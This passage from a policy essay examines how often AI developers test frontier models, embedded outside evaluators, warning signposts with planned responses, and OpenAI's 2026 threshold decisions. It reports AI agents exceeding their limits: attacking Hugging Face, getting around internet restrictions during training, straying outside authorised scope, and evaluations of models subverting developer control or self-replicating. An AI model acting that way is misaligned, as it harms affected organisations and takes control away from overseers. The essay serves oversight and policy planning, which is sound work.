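Other developers' first frameworks were more specific about testing. OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for evaluations whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Its April 2025 revision tied testing mainly to deployment, including internal use of agents that were a substantial advance. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google DeepMind has since revised its framework too. A three-month interval comes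 close to meeting the rule in the ten-month case, but a sixfold increase in compute could include a large jump in ability.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to the mixed approach. It calls for developers to run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which can be dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development. Developers choose the trigger points, so a company could follow the code and still test too rarely. The code also calls for updated reports on a developer's most capable models, generally at least every six months.

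California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. This would inform the state fairly quickly, but developers might not run a new test for each summary.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Such deadlines could reduce delays like OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach, but they apply only after an incident has happened.

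Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. At the current pace, the entire window lasts ten months, which is shorter than the time between audits. Audits could still be used to check whether a developer kept to a more frequent testing schedule.

### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators inside a company could test its models continuously, which would cut the interval between tests almost to zero. In the ten-month case, the 2.5 months the developer would have spent waiting for the next test would become a safety margin. In the 3.5-month case, the safeguards would still be four months late, because continuous testing doesn't make the response faster.

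In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the aim of giving evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

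Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

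Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. It is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report, which is closer to an ordinary outside review than to continuous testing. METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace came from separate work that began well before the new arrangement, McCandlish said in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat.

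OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, these organisations may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Limits |
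|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, in training, tests and internal use | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and possibly the monitoring system | First phase covers that one run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks |
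| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

METR's assessment comes closest to checkpoint testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR sample checkpoints from the run, set its own priorities and design its own experiments. But the assessment is meant to find misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, not to measure how often a model could complete a long cyber operation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe work with a similar focus. These assessments could find early signs that an agent would try to escape its developer's control, but the developer would still need separate tests of whether the agent could succeed.

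The assessments are also temporary. Transluce's covers six weeks, less than half of METR's latest doubling time. When the pilots end, the interval between tests will become long again unless OpenAI extends or repeats them.

Several researchers think the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no industry standards exist and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.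 Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners. He thought the programme might satisfy the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but not Altman's stronger promise.

The publication terms could also delay a warning. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but the public may learn only that some information is missing. The restriction protects OpenAI against rumours but adds to the reporting time in the rule.

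Access to staff and their messages matters because warnings don't always appear in test scores. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert and advised letting the cyber test continue. An evaluator with an employee's access could have seen that decision and questioned it, while one limited to approved employees and one training run might never have heard about it.

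## Choosing signposts and deciding what each should trigger

OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge for themselves what the alert of 27 June meant. The company has since introduced clearer rules for when to escalate a concern, its head of global affairs writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Signposts serve a similar purpose for forecasters and governments, who agree on them before anyone has a result to defend and decide at the same time how to respond when one appears.

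### What makes a signpost useful

A signpost should be specific enough that two people who disagree about AI can agree on whether it has appeared. "Agents complete half of a fixed set of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help" meets this standard, but "Agents are getting good at research" is too vague.

A signpost also has to be hard to explain away. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop on automated AI research held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress or an early plateau, and each group could explain away evidence against its view. If models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect a plateau see a deep limitation, while people who expect rapid progress blame the software tools and predict that the problem will soon disappear.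 If agents automate a growing share of research tasks, people who expect a plateau reply that those were the tasks easiest to describe and check.

Both replies could be right, so the best signposts are results that at least one side called unlikely beforehand. A good example is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

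A signpost has to appear early enough for people to respond. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. A signpost set at full automation would miss any such speed-up.

Whoever has to act on a signpost must be able to see it. A hospital or power company can't see an AI developer's internal test scores, so it depends on the developer to warn it. Lehane wants the law to require prompt written notice when a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* points out that this would cover incidents like those OpenAI had just had.

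Lehane published the proposal on 9 September. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach the next day, at least 29 days after its security team recorded it. A useful rule would therefore need a deadline in days. It would also need to define "materially", because a company could argue that the aggregate statistics in the Medicare portal didn't count.

### Eight signposts and a response to each

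The lead times in months assume a constant hazard rate and a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. They end when agents succeed half the time, unless the table gives a different endpoint.

| Signpost | Who sees it first | Likely lead time | Risk of a false alarm | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: one verified success in 300 runs of a long operation | The developer's testers, or a government body such as AISI | About 10 months; none if a 1% success rate is already dangerous | Low if a person checks the run | Test similar operations within weeks and start the slowest defensive work |
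| Cyber: success in over half of runs once testers supply the blocking step | The same testers | Possibly one release; none if a criminal can supply the step | Moderate, because the step may hold agents back for years | Test that step alone on every new model and vet users who want full cyber access |
| Cyber: success against an active security team in a simulation | The same testers | Little or none for an ordinary company | Low if the defenders are realistic | Withhold the ability from the public and brief operators of essential services |
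| Research: agents complete half of a fixed set of real four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided | The developer's staff | About 17 months to the same rate on four-week tasks, if judgement doesn't block them | High if the tasks get easier over time | Let outsiders check a sample and prepare the next level of security |
| Research: staff credit agents with most of the central ideas behind a new model | The developer's researchers | Perhaps one or two releases | Moderate, because people misremember who thought of what | Get an outside review before the next large training run |
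| Self-sustaining: success half the time at each of the four parts of self-replication | The developer's testers, or a government body | About 7 months to 50% overall and 13 months to 80% | Moderate, because each test starts from a prepared position | Tighten protection of the weights and work with cloud providers on identity checks |
| Self-sustaining: unauthorised action outside a test | The developer's monitors, or the victim | About two months before the Hugging Face attack | Low that it happened, high that it matters | Stop the run, tell anyone affected within days, and look for other routes before restarting |
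| All three: a model scores above the range that forecasters wrote down | The developer, possibly months before the public | Anything from none to 10 months | High after one model, lower after two | Run all dangerous-capability tests before wider internal use |

An agent that succeeds half the time at each of the four parts of self-replication would complete all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), if the parts are independent. Its time horizon would have to double twice more for it to reach 50% overall. For research, going from a six-hour horizon to a 160-hour one takes 4.7 doublings.

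The jump to Claude Mythos Preview shows why the response to an above-trend model should start with more tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the source of the 87-hour estimate, called the advance "completely insane" and noted that the model had completed two of three research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. Todd thought it was too early to tell whether progress had accelerated. Extra tests would have been worthwhile whether or not it had, but a halt would have been hard to defend if the jump had turned out to be much smaller than estimated.

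Waiting for a second model reduces false alarms, but that model should count even if the developer never releases it. Anthropic's internal models made Mythos hard to dismiss as a one-off. Forecasters also need an up-to-date trend for comparison, because almost every new model would look like a warning if compared with the trend from before the acceleration that Epoch AI found.

Unauthorised actions need to be graded by severity. If every incident like the 80 or more that California alleges triggered a complete halt, developers would have a strong reason to record fewer of them.

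### How far one success should move a forecast

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether, within a year, agents will be able to complete a four-week cyber operation half the time. The forecaster starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and learns that testers are about to make 300 runs.

Before seeing the results, the forecaster writes down two probabilities. If agents will reach that level within a year, there is a 90% chance that the 300 runs will include a success. If they won't, there is still a 30% chance, because the agent might get lucky or might be good only at the early stages of its development and then stall. The update follows from Bayes' rule:

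new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the danger is close ÷ chance of the result if it isn't)

One verified success triples the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, which raises the forecast from 20% to 43%. The table also shows how other results would change the forecast.

| Result | Chance if the danger is close | Chance if it isn't | Forecast after starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one verified success in 300 runs | 90% | 30% | 43% |
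| No success in 300 runs | 10% | 70% | 3% |
| No success in 10 runs | 80% | 98% | 17% |
| At least one unchecked success in 300 runs, when the scorer wrongly passes 1% of failures | 99.5% | 96.6% | 20% |

Ten failures barely change the forecast because the forecaster expected them either way. An unchecked success is almost worthless for the same reason.

A sceptic who started at 2% would rise only to 6% after the verified success. The two forecasters agree about what the result means but started with different forecasts. A third person who thinks the success equally likely whether or not the danger is close should not change their forecast. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) was a pilot study to find where experts disagree most about the implications of such measurements. Writing both probabilities down before a test shows whether people disagree about the starting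 point or about the evidence.

Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the model that produced the first success also scores above trend, which by itself would double the odds. Applying both updates in full gives a forecast of 60%. But a model capable of the first success would probably have scored above trend anyway, so the score adds less evidence. If it multiplies the odds by only 1.2, the forecast is 47%.

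### Signposts that others have published

The AI Futures Project, whose leaders produced *AI 2027*, tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months of new evidence. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his forecast earlier by a similar amount.

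The milestone depends on how much a company values its agents, so mastering a benchmark isn't enough to reach it. But companies are unlikely to face the choice in its definition openly, and the definition doesn't include what to do when the milestone is reached.

OpenAI asked its researchers a milder version of the question and reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Infobae reports that in another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. These answers are weak evidence because they are hypothetical, and they concern research teams rather than a whole company's engineering staff. Still, if OpenAI repeated the headcount question every quarter, a rise from 40% towards 100% would show that the Automated Coder milestone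 was approaching.

OpenAI's policy proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), concentrates on who receives the information. Developers would share measurements of recursive self-improvement with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and certified outside assessors would periodically check the measurements. CAISI would also test the most capable models before public release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

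The proposal doesn't name a level of self-improvement that should trigger a response, and it acknowledges that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the proposal relies on metrics for both self-improvement and loss of control that do not yet exist.

OpenAI's voluntary reports show how ambiguous the available measures are. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) puts the median researcher's daily use of coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, at more than $600 by mid-August and $2,400 by October. The increase could come from more capable agents, from staff running more of them at once, or from wasteful habits. It is weak evidence of whether agents can choose what to research, and high-level planning was still a rare use of them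 up to August. Infobae reports that one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long, while others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop".

Toner and colleagues separate early indicators from late ones. Tests of research ability can give early notice because models gain abilities before companies make full use of them. Measures of spending, hiring and delegation reflect real work but usually lag. Hiring could lag badly, since agents might take over much of the research before a company changed its hiring.

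They divide research work into levels, from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, and they warned that evidence about these might appear only shortly before full automation. In the meantime, they suggest watching how quickly agents advance through the lower levels. They rate three of their indicators as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: success at long tasks, the pace of improvement in AI research, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies.

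### What happened when models crossed thresholds

OpenAI's safety framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's claim that early versions of that model helped improve its training. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. Anyone who began preparing for Critical when OpenAI announced High therefore had about seven months.

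| Date in 2026 | Trigger | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High for cybersecurity | Released the model |
| July and August | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity | Began a limited release two days later and limited its full cyber abilities to a few testers |
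| 20 September | An agent in training got around its internet restrictions | Paused most tool-using work with its most capable models |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Cancelled the release |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and High for self-improvement | Released the model with added safeguards |

The thresholds changed OpenAI's behavior. Fortune (2026) reports that early evidence of Astra's cyber abilities led the company to tighten its internal security. But OpenAI released the models that crossed the thresholds. It paused work mainly after agents had misbehaved, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests raised concerns about safety and alignment, as Sunil (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*.

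This distinction is reasonable if the safeguards work. A very capable model may be safe to release behind strong protections, while an agent that has just escaped its restrictions shows that the protections have failed. But a pause triggered by an incident comes too late to prevent it. The cancelled release is the better example of a warning that worked, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public had the model.

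The pauses were also short. OpenAI announced the second one by 25 September, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that training had recently resumed, after the company cut off the models' internet access. That pause lasted less than eight weeks, about half of METR's latest doubling time. OpenAI released the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks after cancelling that model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) examines in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the replacement was the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for self-improvement.

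Anthropic weakened the link between signposts and pauses in February. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But outsiders can no longer tell whether a signpost will trigger a pause, because that now depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, and every company's best models may be secret.

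Anthropic has still paused some work voluntarily. In August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. But when it announced in November that it had met its disputed research threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications. Lehane has proposed shared standards, which do not yet exist, for when developers should slow down or stop. These would reduce the penalty for pausing first.

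### Acting early on weak evidence, or late on strong evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early, limited evidence may impose unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the danger arrives. Toner and colleagues' findings make waiting less attractive, because new data may not settle the disagreement in time.

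An action is worthwhile if the probability of the danger, multiplied by the harm the action would prevent, exceeds the loss the action would cause. Suppose a timely response would prevent 100 units of harm, and that the loss would be 1 unit for extra tests, 15 for stronger security and 40 for a halt. The tests are then worthwhile above a probability of 1%, the security above 15% and the halt above 40%. The forecaster who started at 20% would have supported the tests and the security from the start, and would narrowly support a halt after the verified success raised the forecast to 43%. The sceptic, now at 6%, would support only the tests.

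If Naam is right that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, thresholds based on benchmarks will cause expensive false alarms. His evidence is a good reason not to halt research over one high score. It is a weaker argument against cyber safeguards, since attackers can often discard failed attempts and agents have already broken into real organisations.

Other critics consider the thresholds far too weak. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that one of the company's tests for Critical requires progress at five times the normal pace for several months. It estimates that about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the threshold was met. At that pace, this would take about seven months. Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up. The critique adds that OpenAI has not defined a "generational improvement" or "several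 months", and that self-improvement was the only category in its GPT-5.5 system card that no outside evaluator had assessed.

The critique proposes that developers halt when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, reaches two months. That would be a clearer rule, but two months of work is about 330 hours, and METR's tasks become unreliable above 16 hours. Testers would have to build and time much longer tasks before they could enforce the rule. At the latest pace, the horizon takes almost 16 months to grow from 16 hours to 330. Naam would also expect the rule to trigger too early. If his 33-fold gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's real work applied here, a two-month horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to only about ten hours of real research.

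When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on the default. OpenAI's proposal makes release the default by letting a developer go ahead if CAISI runs out of time. If the developer had to wait instead, slow testing would delay its release, so it would have a reason to help CAISI finish. But an underfunded agency could then hold up a harmless model for months. A compromise would be to allow a limited release at the deadline and withhold the abilities that CAISI had not finished testing.

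Some preparations are worth making under either view. Toner and colleagues recommend strengthening defences against AI-assisted attacks and writing emergency plans for a rapid improvement in capabilities. Better defences would be useful even if Naam is right, because people already misuse current models. Governments and developers could also agree now on who can order a halt, which work it would cover and what evidence would justify ending it. Negotiating those terms is far less disruptive than a halt, and waiting to do so until a signpost appears would use up part of the warning time.
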